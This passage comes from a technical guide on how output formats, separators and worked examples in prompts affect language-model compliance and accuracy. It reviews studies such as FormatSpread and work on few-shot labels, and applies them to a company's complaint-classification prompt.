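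Mistral averaged only 3.4 with `[SEP]`, mainly because none of its outputs complied in three of the four tests. In the fourth, it scored 13.6 with `[SEP]`, compared with 30.2 with a Python list, 20.8 with one item per line and 0.0 with bullet points.

Another problem with the key-phrase results is that Llama's bulleted lists complied every time, yet scored 0.2 without reasoning and 0.0 with it. The appendix may explain this, because the key-phrase prompts printed there ask for a "binary list", a phrase that belongs to the task with ones and zeros. If the models received that wording, a model that wrote ones and zeros would have complied and scored zero. The wording may also be just a copying error in the appendix, which also prints the separator with angle brackets where the main text has square ones.

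For data with named fields, Do and colleagues compared JSON with YAML, a similar format that relies on line breaks and indentation. JSON had higher average compliance, 61.0% to 44.0%, and higher estimated quality for all four models. Mistral complied with YAML only 5% of the time and tended to produce numbered fields such as "TASK_1" and "TASK_2" instead of the required single field with several values. Llama complied more often with YAML than with JSON, but its estimated quality was lower with YAML.

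In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) also found that when small models extracted information from clinical notes, a standard parser accepted JSON without manual correction more often than YAML or XML. Parsing failed less often with larger models and more targeted prompts, and more often with longer documents.

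### Examples, repetition and training

Do and colleagues then tried to make ChatGPT's performance less dependent on the wrapping. They measured how much its scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, varied across the seven kinds of wrapping. In their main result, fine-tuning (further training of the model) reduced the variance from 235.33 to 0.71.

The first figure, 235.33, is the variance of SysE, which counts an answer only if it is both compliant and correct. The paper defines its measure as the variance of EstTrueE, but the printed EstTrueE scores have a variance of 61.1. The same mix-up affects most of the other printed variances, so this table recalculates all of them from the individual scores.

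| Remedy | Mean compliance | Mean SysE | Mean EstTrueE | Variance of SysE | Variance of EstTrueE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 43.5 | 59.8 | 235.3 | 61.1 |
| Format instruction three times | 68.5% | 42.4 | 58.3 | 377.7 | 146.8 |
| One worked example | 79.2% | 45.8 | 57.9 | 172.7 | 43.8 |
| Five worked examples | 85.3% | 45.5 | 53.2 | 111.8 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 73.5 | 73.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

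Repeating the instruction increased the variation between formats on a like-for-like comparison, although Do and colleagues conclude that repetition reduces it. The increase came from the format that gives the model a sentence to fill in. Three copies of the placeholder made it unclear which one the model should complete, and compliance fell from 96.4% to 9.4%. For the other six kinds of wrapping, average compliance rose from 69.1% to 78.3%, and the variance of EstTrueE fell from 63.4 to 19.3. Repetition may therefore help with an instruction that describes a mark, but a template should appear only once.

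Worked examples raised compliance while EstTrueE fell. The newly compliant outputs may have been less accurate than the rest, so the fall doesn't prove that the examples made the answers worse. Based on the scores, the true average accuracy was between 43.5% and 70.5% without examples, and between 45.5% and 60.1% with five. Those ranges overlap, so accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

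An example can also get a model to use a format it otherwise ignores. Gemma 2B, a small model, never used double square brackets when the prompt only described them, even when the instruction appeared five times. With one example, it used them 84% of the time.

Fine-tuning used 6,500 questions, with more in the formats that ChatGPT handled worst, and cost about 64 US dollars. It nearly eliminated the differences between formats and raised average accuracy. Part of that gain may be unrelated to format, since the training questions came from MMLU's own training set. The model also trained on the same seven kinds of wrapping that the test used, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other kinds.

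### JSON, XML and labels within the text

More recent work confirms that format still matters. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON, XML and inline key-value pairs on 13 open models and seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks involved picking out details, such as a date or a destination, from requests to a voice assistant or similar system. The other three involved finding names and other entities in text. Changing the format moved the F1 score by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

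A 2-point gap may not justify changing a working program, but a 46-point gap makes the format one of the most important choices in the prompt. Lepagnol and colleagues therefore suggest testing the formats on a small set of labelled examples and picking the best one for each combination of model and dataset.

Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Lost in Formatting*, help explain where large gaps come from. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of six formats. Some formats list the entities on their own, and others repeat the whole text with labels in it. For the sentence "Priya bought a kettle in Leeds", three of the formats would look roughly like this:

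```text
[{"type": "PERSON", "text": "Priya"}, {"type": "PLACE", "text": "Leeds"}]

<PERSON>Priya</PERSON> bought a kettle in <PLACE>Leeds</PLACE>.

Priya|PERSON bought|O a|O kettle|O in|O Leeds|PLACE .|O
```

The gap was largest on BC5CDR, a set of biomedical texts that average 188 words and 19 entity mentions each. Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 45.0 when it listed the entities as tuples (short bracketed pairs) and 66.0 when it listed them in JSON. It scored 88.2 with XML tags in the text and 89.7 with a label on every word. When the models wrote lists, they often skipped entities. The smaller ones also tended to repeat the same entity until they reached the output limit. Going through the text word by word makes both errors less likely, though the output is much longer.

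On PHEE, whose texts are short and contain about one item each, most models did slightly better with lists. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.3 with tuples and 69.5 with a label on every word. Ravikumar and colleagues found no format that was best everywhere.

Fine-tuning removed the differences between formats in ChatGPT's multiple-choice answers but not in these tests. The tasks are very different, since the multiple-choice formats only wrap a single letter, while a list or a labelled text changes how the model works through the source. *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) also reports that training on many formats did not improve small models' performance, although some formats were consistently better than others.

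The complaint task is closer to PHEE than to BC5CDR because its output has only two parts. If the company later wants every product and fault in a long complaint, it should test tags within the text before choosing a JSON list.

### Separators in the prompt

The marks inside a prompt can affect the answers even when the output format stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced a method called FormatSpread to measure this effect. It varies details such as the mark after a field name, the spacing between fields, capital letters and the numbering of options. If $m(p_i, D)$ is the accuracy on dataset $D$ with prompt format $p_i$, then

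$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread saves calls by concentrating on the formats that look most promising:

1. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It draws a random plausible accuracy for each format from these estimates and picks the format with the highest draw.
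3. It tests that format on a small batch of questions, updates the estimate and repeats.
4. Halfway through its budget, it switches to looking for the lowest accuracy.

With 51,200 calls, this method's estimate was within one point of the true spread. Dividing the calls evenly among the formats gave an estimate that was off by about four points.

Across 53 tasks and several Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of just ten prompt formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. On one task with four possible labels, Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% when the prompt had colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when it had spaces instead. Guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have biased the model towards wrong labels.

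Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by checking which permitted answer had the highest probability. When they scored the generated text instead, accuracy varied more between formats, partly because some outputs didn't contain a valid answer. A single format change moved accuracy by at least five points 11% of the time when they scored probabilities and 24% of the time when they scored text. Invalid answers therefore explain only part of the variation.

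A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of scores across formats, but they consider it valid for someone building a system to choose a single format that works well enough.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, looked only at the separator between worked examples. They tried 30 characters, made up of punctuation marks, other symbols and the line break, and changed nothing else. These are the results on MMLU:

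| Model | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (hash mark) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 45.6 |

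Qwen's spread is slightly larger than the figure in the paper's summary, because the detailed results include a score of 40.1% with a dollar sign. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points. The larger Llama model was not consistently more stable than the smaller one. On a test of common-sense questions, its spread was 40.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the smaller model.

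Su and colleagues also say that changing the character can put any model in the lead. The full MMLU results don't support that for the three small models, because Qwen or Gemma comes first with each of the 30 characters and Llama 3.1 8B never does.

The test separated examples less clearly than most real prompts do. According to the paper's instructions for reproducing it, only the separator character stood between one example's answer and the next question, with no line break or space around it, so an example could end in "B?" and run straight into the next question. The question mark was the worst separator in several of the tests, possibly because it made the answer look doubtful. Su and colleagues did not test a blank line, which the complaint prompt uses between its examples.

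### Wrong answers or missed ones

Whether these spreads matter to a user depends on how Su and colleagues extracted the answers. They had to score GPT-4o's written replies because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities that their usual method needs. This implies that they scored the open models by taking the most probable answer option. That method always produces an answer, so the spread in the open models came from the separator changing which option was most probable, and none of it from parse failures. The written answers may have changed less, since Hua and colleagues found this kind of scoring fragile.

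GPT-4o's result is more doubtful. The original text pattern failed to extract the model's answers, so Su and colleagues wrote a new one. The new pattern accepts a letter from A to D, with or without a closing parenthesis, only if a full stop, a space, a line break or the end of the reply follows. If GPT-4o imitated the examples and wrote "B?", the pattern would find no answer.

GPT-4o's three lowest scores came with the question mark (33.0%), the colon (48.9%) and the exclamation mark (61.0%). A model could easily write any of these marks after its answer letter, and the pattern would then reject the answer. Without the question mark and the colon, the spread falls from 45.6 to 17.6 points, close to that of Llama 3.1 70B. Missed answers therefore probably caused much of GPT-4o's spread, but the paper does not report how many replies went unmatched.

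### Naming the separator

Su and colleagues also told the model which separator the prompt used, with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by X". This raised average accuracy across the 30 characters for all three models they tried it on.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% to 42.7% | 44.2% to 49.2% | 29.9% to 57.8% |
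| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% to 63.9% | 48.1% to 51.5% | 81.7% to 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% to 76.5% | 68.7% to 70.2% | 52.2% to 77.8% |

MMLU gives the cleanest comparison because its prompts already had an introductory line and the main change was mentioning the separator. On the other two tests, Su and colleagues seem to have added the whole line. They did not test an introduction that left out the separator, so some of the large gain on common-sense questions may come from telling the model that it was about to read example questions.

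Naming the separator helped robustness less than it helped average accuracy. The spread in accuracy across separators fell in five of the nine combinations and rose in the other four. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, it grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points, because accuracy rose greatly with most separators but barely with the underscore.

For prompts that don't name the separator, Su and colleagues recommend a line break or an exclamation mark. That advice fits the open models better than it fits GPT-4o, which scored below its average with both. Its low score with the exclamation mark may again reflect missed answers.

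Researchers have proposed several ways to make models less sensitive to such formatting details, but they tested them on different tasks and models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared several of these methods under the same conditions, using 52 tasks and eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

### Marks for the complaint task

The company could replace `###` with two pairs of tags:

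```text
Write the summary between <summary> and </summary>, then the
category between <category> and </category>.
```

The program can then find the category even if the model adds an introduction or closing remark. It should search for the tags as plain text, because ampersands have a special meaning in XML and a strict parser would reject a summary that mentions "Marks & Spencer".

The evidence for tags comes from old models and from a test that also printed the tags in the prompt, so the company should compare them with `###` and `@@@` on its own model. It could run all three on the same 200 complaints with known categories and count the outputs that are both compliant and correct. With a sample of that size, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. If the results are that close, the company should choose the format that is easiest to parse.

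The few-shot prompt can keep the blank lines between examples. If the output keeps `###`, the prompt should not also put `###` between examples, since the model might then write it after the category as well. If the company prefers another separator between examples, it can name it in the instruction, which adds a few words.

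## Adding worked examples

The two solved complaints in the few-shot prompt show both the format and how to do the task, for instance that a parcel stuck in the post belongs under Delivery. Examples help far more reliably with the format than with the task, and they help most with the format when the prompt also states the rule.

### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested what models learn from examples by changing their labels. They ran six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples, either with correct labels or with labels drawn at random from the permitted set, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

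Models did much better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples, but replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a further test on two of the models, examples with only wrong labels kept at least 92% of the improvement over no examples in three of the four combinations of model and task type. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score fell nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

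Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points for models that had to predict the label. Random words still worked better than no labels. The examples seem to have worked mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels exist and that a label follows each input.

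These results measure accuracy, not compliance. The software chose the most probable of the permitted labels, so no answer could break the format. Most of the models also had not been trained to follow instructions. The complaint prompt already lists its four categories, so its examples can add less about the label set than the examples in this test did. A newer model may also learn more from correct labels, and nothing in the study supports using wrong ones.

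### Taking away the format rule

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured compliance directly in six audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text. The models had to transcribe speech, name a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer questions about a recording. Some prompts required a fixed format, such as capital letters, JSON or a set opening phrase, and others required step-by-step reasoning. A program checked the fixed formats. GPT-5 mini judged whether an output contained reasoning, and a human check of 300 of its judgements found 99% agreement.

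The study used three versions of the prompts. In the first, every example and every test item included the recording, a description of the task and the format rule. The second version left out the format rule, and the third left out the task description as well. The example outputs had the correct format in all three versions.

The table shows compliance for the first two stages. The columns for one to eight examples are averages over those eight settings.

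| Model | Rule, no examples | Rule, one example | Rule, one to eight | No rule, one example | No rule, one to eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 57.1% | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 33.8% | 71.4% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 72.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 58.5% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 85.1% | 89.9% |
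| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 69.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 91.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

With the rule in place, a single example raised Phi-4-Multimodal from 60.1% to 98.6% and BLSP-Emo from 66.8% to 98.0%. Further examples added at most 3.6 points on average. Qwen2-Audio still performed poorly no matter how many examples it had.

When prompts included examples but not the rule, compliance fell in every model. It fell most in DeSTA2.5-Audio and both versions of Gemini, by 19 to 28 points on average over one to eight examples. These models had followed the rule best when they had no examples, so a model that follows a stated rule well may still be poor at inferring one. DeSTA2.5-Audio complied 95.5% of the time with the rule alone, but only 33.8% of the time with one example and no rule. Phi-4-Multimodal did much worse than DeSTA2.5-Audio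 with the rule alone, but much better with one example alone.

Whether the rule alone or the examples alone work better depends on the model. The examples did better by about 30 points for Phi-4-Multimodal and 22 for BLSP-Emo, while the rule did better by 24 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio and by 11 to 20 for Gemini. The other two models did about equally well either way, and every model did best with both.

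One likely reason for the low scores without a rule is that a single example fits many rules. If an example output is "HAPPY", the capitals may be a requirement or just the way someone typed that label. Several examples in capitals make a requirement more plausible. DeSTA2.5-Audio's figures fit this explanation. It scored 33.8% with one example and averaged 71.4% over one to eight, which implies an average of about 77% with two to eight.

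### Taking away the task description

The last stage left only recordings and formatted outputs in the prompt. Piao and colleagues excluded the task of answering questions about recordings from this stage because the prompt no longer contained the questions. On the other three tasks, removing the description raised average compliance for most models. Compliance rose from 89.6% to 96.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal and from 79.7% to 88.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni, but fell by 2 to 3 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio and BLSP-Emo.

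Piao and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were a distraction. GPT-5 had reworded them so that each example in a prompt described the task differently, and removing them left a more regular pattern. A description that doesn't specify the format may also lead a model to answer in its usual style. The study can't separate these explanations, but both are reasons to use the same text around every example.

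When the prompt described the task, adding more examples hardly changed task performance. Reasoning written by a stronger model did not help either. Without the description, performance on the fixed-format prompts got worse, most clearly in DeSTA2.5-Audio's transcriptions and Qwen2-Audio's judgements of gender. The models could copy the form of the example outputs without identifying the task.

### Shuffled labels and blocked attention

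Two further tests checked which parts of the examples Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal used. Both tests used the fixed formats and recordings with no text instructions.

In one test, Piao and colleagues shuffled the labels so that each recording was paired with another recording's answer. Compliance did not change, and accuracy on emotion stayed about the same. Accuracy on gender fell only for Qwen2.5-Omni with many examples, but transcription became noticeably worse. Mismatched emotion labels are still useful as a list of the four emotions, whereas a transcript of a different recording gives no clue that the task is to write down the speaker's words.

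The other test blocked the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of its input when it computes the next token. Blocking the example labels reduced accuracy on emotion and gender to nearly zero in both models. Blocking the example recordings usually did less damage, although it also ruined Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on gender. Both kinds of blocking made transcription worse.

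Random guessing between the two gender labels would score about 50%, so an accuracy of nearly zero means the models must have stopped giving recognisable labels. This is good evidence that they had relied on the example labels to determine which answers were allowed, and weaker evidence about whether they could distinguish the speakers' voices.

### How far the audio results apply to text

The results on format probably carry over to text models, because the outputs and their formats were text, and Min and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for wrong labels in text models. The gains may be smaller in text models, though. Earlier studies found that audio-language models follow instructions less well than the text models they come from, so an example may have helped the audio-language models more. Piao and colleagues did not test the text versions.

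The lack of improvement in task performance is the least safe result to apply to text. A model that connects sound with words poorly may fail to learn from a recording but still learn from a written example. The largest set of results on text suggests that examples can improve answers as well as format.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included classifying notes, extracting symptoms and assigning billing codes. Each model was tested separately with no examples, with five randomly chosen examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. An output was valid if a program could read it in the required format.

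With no examples, 88 of the 95 models produced valid output more than 80% of the time. With five examples, 91 did, and the share of valid output rose for 81 models. Step-by-step prompting lowered that share for 62 models. It adds text around the answer, and each extra line can depart from the expected format.

Examples also raised the overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, for 91 of the models.

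| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.7 | 24.4 |

Part of the gain must come from format, because the score depends on both format and content. Wu and colleagues replaced each invalid output with a random label in classification tasks and counted it as empty in extraction tasks. A model that scores 44 with 80% valid output, and gets no credit for the rest, would reach 55 if the rest became valid and were equally accurate, even if it understood the text no better. The strongest models probably produced well over 80% valid output to begin with, so format is unlikely to explain all of their gains.

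Examples substantially improved results on extraction tasks, and Wu and colleagues think this is because they clarified definitions. An annotated note can show whether "no fever" counts as a symptom, which an instruction to extract symptoms leaves unclear. The audio tasks had fewer such conventions to learn, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. This suggests that examples are most useful when the required answer depends on local conventions.

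### Reasoning models

Piao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. When the prompt included the rule but no examples, thinking raised compliance from 91.9% to 98.7%. Adding one example brought both versions above 99%. When the prompt omitted the rule, compliance averaged 78.8% with thinking on and 80.7% with it off. Thinking seems to have helped the model apply a given rule, but not infer one from examples.

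DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, gained 7.2 points from examples in the clinical tests, so examples harmed neither reasoning model. Both models date from 2025, though, and examples can do little to improve the format of a newer model's output if it nearly always complies with a written rule. The main reason to give it examples would be to show how the company wants difficult cases handled.

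### A written rule without examples

A short rule can make examples unnecessary when the format is simple. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, to label online comments as "True" or "False". They used zero, two or four examples, with and without a system prompt, which is text a developer sets before the conversation. The system prompt told the model to respond only with one of the two words.

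With that written rule, compliance was nearly perfect even without examples, and accuracy stayed about the same as the researchers added examples. Without the rule, almost no outputs complied when the prompt had no examples. Adding examples then raised compliance a great deal, but never to the level reached with the rule.

The test compares a rule with no rule, so it doesn't show that the rule had to be in the system prompt. A strict length limit may also have made the zero-shot result look worse. Desai and colleagues usually allowed only 5 tokens for questions of this kind. If they did so here, a reply that began with an explanation failed even if a proper answer would have followed.

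Phi-4-Multimodal needed an example to comply reliably with its rules, while Phi-3.5-mini did not. The formats differed as well as the models, so either could have contributed. "Respond only with True or False" leaves almost nothing to interpret. A rule that requires JSON or a set closing phrase has more details that a model can get wrong, and the complaint format lies somewhere in between.

Removing examples can still cause problems in a system designed around them. Desai and colleagues compared their zero-shot results with those of HELM, an older evaluation project that used few-shot prompts, for the same three models on eight sets of questions with free-text answers. The models ranked differently on four of the eight sets. On one set, Llama 2 70B never produced an answer that the zero-shot program could score. Some tests also kept HELM's 25-token limit, which left enough room for an answer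 only when examples had taught the model to skip its introduction. The two projects differed in other settings too, including the exact versions of Llama, so the missing examples may not explain every change.

### Skewed labels

Examples can also bias a model towards the labels they contain. In the test on Phi-3.5-mini, half of the examples had the label "True", but only 10.8% of the real comments did. When the prompt had no written rule, the model's predictions moved towards an even split as the number of examples rose.

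If a model answered "True" for 50% of comments when only 10.8% should have received that label, at least 39.2% of its answers would be wrong. The shift did not go that far, and overall accuracy still rose with more examples because many more outputs followed the format. Anyone who looked only at accuracy or compliance would have missed the bias. With the written rule, predictions barely changed as the number of examples rose, which is another reason to keep the rule when adding examples.

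The complaint prompt has a more obvious skew. Its two examples are labeled Delivery and Product, so Billing and Service appear only in the instruction. The company can check for bias by comparing how often the model chooses each category with how often that category is correct. If 30% of a test set concerns billing and the model chooses Billing 15% of the time, the examples are one possible cause of the gap.

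### Copied content

A model may copy an example's content as well as its format. The coat example ends with "The customer wants a replacement." That sentence has the right form for the second half of a summary, so the model might write it about a customer who asked for a refund or for nothing at all. The output would still pass every format check, because it would have two sentences, a separator and a valid category.

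A short program can look for this by finding runs of five words that an output shares with the examples but not with the complaint:

```python
def copied(output, complaint, examples, n=5):
    def runs(text):
        words = text.lower().split()
        return {tuple(words[i:i + n]) for i in range(len(words) - n + 1)}
    return (runs(output) & runs(examples)) - runs(complaint)
```

`examples` is the text of all the examples in the prompt. The function would flag the invented request for a replacement, but it would also flag harmless stock phrases, so a person has to read the flagged outputs. It would miss an idea that the model copied but reworded.

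If every example summary ends with a request, the model may end every summary with one. Varying the examples reduces this risk, so at least one should have no request in either the complaint or the summary.

### Inline examples and chat turns

The few-shot complaint prompt puts its examples inline, in the same message as the instruction and the new complaint. Models trained for conversation also accept the same examples as earlier turns of a chat, with each example input as a user message and each example output as the model's reply.

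Li and Ni (2026) found in *Measured or Real?* that the layout of the examples made a large difference for some small models. They tested four models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, using four wordings of the instruction. The prompts had no examples, two inline examples, or the same two examples as chat turns. The table shows accuracy averaged over the wordings, with the lowest inline score in the last column.

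| Model | No examples | Two inline | Two as chat turns | Two inline, worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 67% | 89% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 33% | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% | 46% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Three of the four models did worse with inline examples than with no examples, and the chat layout removed the loss each time. With the chat layout, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B did better than they had with no examples. Falcon3 3B did equally well with either layout.

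The harm also depended on how the instruction was worded. Llama 3.2 3B lost 10 to 13 points under three of the wordings and more than 50 under the fourth. Li and Ni attribute the loss to the combination of the examples, the wording and the model's chat format. A developer who tried only inline examples could easily choose the wrong model. In a larger comparison that also varied the order of the answer options, Qwen2 1.5B trailed Llama 3.2 3B by 3.8 points with no examples but led it by 16.6 with two inline examples.

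These figures measure accuracy, not compliance. Li and Ni took the most probable option letter at the start of the reply instead of letting the models write an answer, which could exaggerate the effect of layout. When the examples were chat turns, the model's earlier replies were all single letters, so a letter was the natural way to begin the next one. Inline examples give a weaker cue about how to start the reply, and a model about to write a sentence may have given the letters similar probabilities. The effect on written answers could be smaller, but an inline prompt that makes a model more likely to open with a sentence would also cause format failures.

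The comparison covers one pair of examples, one set of questions and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Still, chat turns did at least as well on average for all four models, which is a reason to try them first. Wu and colleagues also used chat turns in the clinical tests wherever a model supported conversation.

### Examples that contradict the instruction

Examples and instructions can conflict by accident. For instance, someone might change the required length in the complaint prompt from three sentences to two but leave the old three-sentence examples in place.

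It is hard to predict which would prevail. *Open-domain Implicit Format Control for Large Language Model Generation* (2024) reports that models often failed to follow the format of a single user-supplied example. Further training on such examples improved compliance with little effect on the helpfulness of responses. Piao and colleagues' results without the format rule also show that a few examples may not be enough to override a model's habits. But neither study tested a written rule alongside examples that broke it, and a model given eight examples with the same pattern may well follow it.

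In one test, Desai and colleagues told models to respond with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models in the study, 47 got all 52 questions wrong. Some may have been unable to find the route, but any model that obeyed the rule was certain to fail. Writing out a two-step example would have exposed the mistake before the test began.

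The company can take the same precaution with the complaint prompt. Before using an example, it should run the example's output through the checker it uses for real outputs, including the sentence count, and repeat this whenever the rule changes. To see how its model handles a conflict between the rule and the examples, the company can keep the two-sentence rule, change the examples to three sentences, and count how many outputs have two sentences and how many have three.

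### How many examples to use

A single example is a sensible starting point when the prompt states the rule, because it gave most of the gain in compliance in the audio tests. Min and colleagues found that accuracy improved little beyond eight examples. More examples can make a model perform worse, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B in Dwivedi and Soni's news test.

Adding hundreds of examples brings only small gains. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o mini up to 300 fixed examples on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300.

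Another method used a search program to pick the five examples closest in meaning to each question. Accuracy was 75.8% when the program chose from a pool of 100 examples and 78.3% when it chose from 300. Five examples chosen this way did about as well as hundreds of fixed ones, with a far shorter prompt.

The best method on each test was not significantly better than the second-best. The researchers did not test whether it was significantly better than using no examples, which is the more useful comparison here. That gap varied by test. On arithmetic, accuracy was 54.5% with no examples and 66.0% with five examples chosen from 300. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, using no examples did best, at 90.0%.

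Choosing examples for each complaint would let the company show the model how its staff classified similar cases. It would also make the prompt harder to check, because every past complaint in the pool would need a compliant summary and a correct category. For a new complaint about a kettle, the search might retrieve five past complaints about delivery, making the model more likely to choose Delivery. A small fixed set is easier to maintain, and the company can move to a searchable pool if most of the remaining errors occur on unusual cases.

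### Examples for the complaint task

The two examples in the original few-shot prompt need changing for two reasons. They leave out half of the categories, as noted above. Both complaints also happen to have two sentences, so a model could infer that each sentence of the complaint should become one sentence of the summary. That pattern would fail on a long complaint. This set avoids both problems:

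| Complaint | Output |
|---|---|
| My parcel was due on Monday and it is now Friday. The tracking page has not changed since Tuesday. | The customer's parcel is four days late. The tracking page has shown no change since Tuesday. `### Delivery` |
| The zip on my new coat broke the first time I used it and I would like a replacement. | The zip on the customer's new coat broke on first use. The customer wants a replacement. `### Product` |
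| I rang twice about a missing invoice. The first person cut me off. The second promised to ring back by noon. Nobody did. I would like an apology. | Staff cut off one call about a missing invoice and never made a promised return call. The customer wants an apology. `### Service` |
| My discount code took nothing off the price, although your email said it was valid until Sunday. Please refund the difference. | The customer's discount code did not reduce the price during its stated period. The customer wants a refund of the difference. `### Billing` |

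The complaints have two, one, five and two sentences, while every summary has two. The parcel complaint makes no request, and its summary doesn't include one. The Service example mentions an invoice to show that a complaint about how staff behaved doesn't belong under Billing just because it involves a bill. The instruction doesn't explain this decision about the company's own categories.

With a chat model, the company can put the instruction in the system prompt and give the examples as earlier turns. Each user message should contain only a complaint, laid out exactly like the new one, and each reply should contain only the finished output, without the "Output:" label that the inline version needs. Chat turns also remove the need to choose a separator between examples. If the model tends not to follow early instructions, as Google warns about Gemini 3, the company can repeat the format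 rule after the new complaint.

It should then compare this prompt with the zero-shot version and a one-example version on the same complaints. The examples add roughly 150 words to every request. If the zero-shot prompt already produces the required format almost every time, the examples are worth keeping only if they also improve the categories or summaries.

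## What a required format does to the quality of the answer

Even if nearly all of the company's outputs comply, the model may be choosing worse categories than it would if it answered freely. The format penalty, also called the format tax, is this loss in quality, $Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{format}}$, where $Q$ is a measure of content quality such as the percentage of complaints that get the right category. Both values must come from the same model and the same complaints. The scorer must also ignore compliance, as TrueE does, because otherwise missing separators would inflate the penalty.

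Suppose the company runs a free-form prompt and a formatted prompt on 200 complaints. Only the free-form answer is right on 14 of them, and only the formatted answer is right on 6. The format's penalty is therefore 8 out of 200, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, which several studies in this section use, uses only the 20 complaints where the results differ. If the format had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still happen about 12% of the time, so this penalty could easily be due to chance.

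### A dispute over prompts and parsers

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute over how large the penalty is. It tested five models, all now obsolete, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The schemas had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. This table gives the accuracy of four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over several prompt wordings.

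| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Parse failures with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no parse failures, so its answers must have got worse. Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, and parse failures would account for about 52 of them if its unparsed replies were as accurate as its text answers but scored zero. Tam and colleagues conclude that parse failures were not the main cause of the gaps, but that is probably wrong for Claude 3 Haiku.

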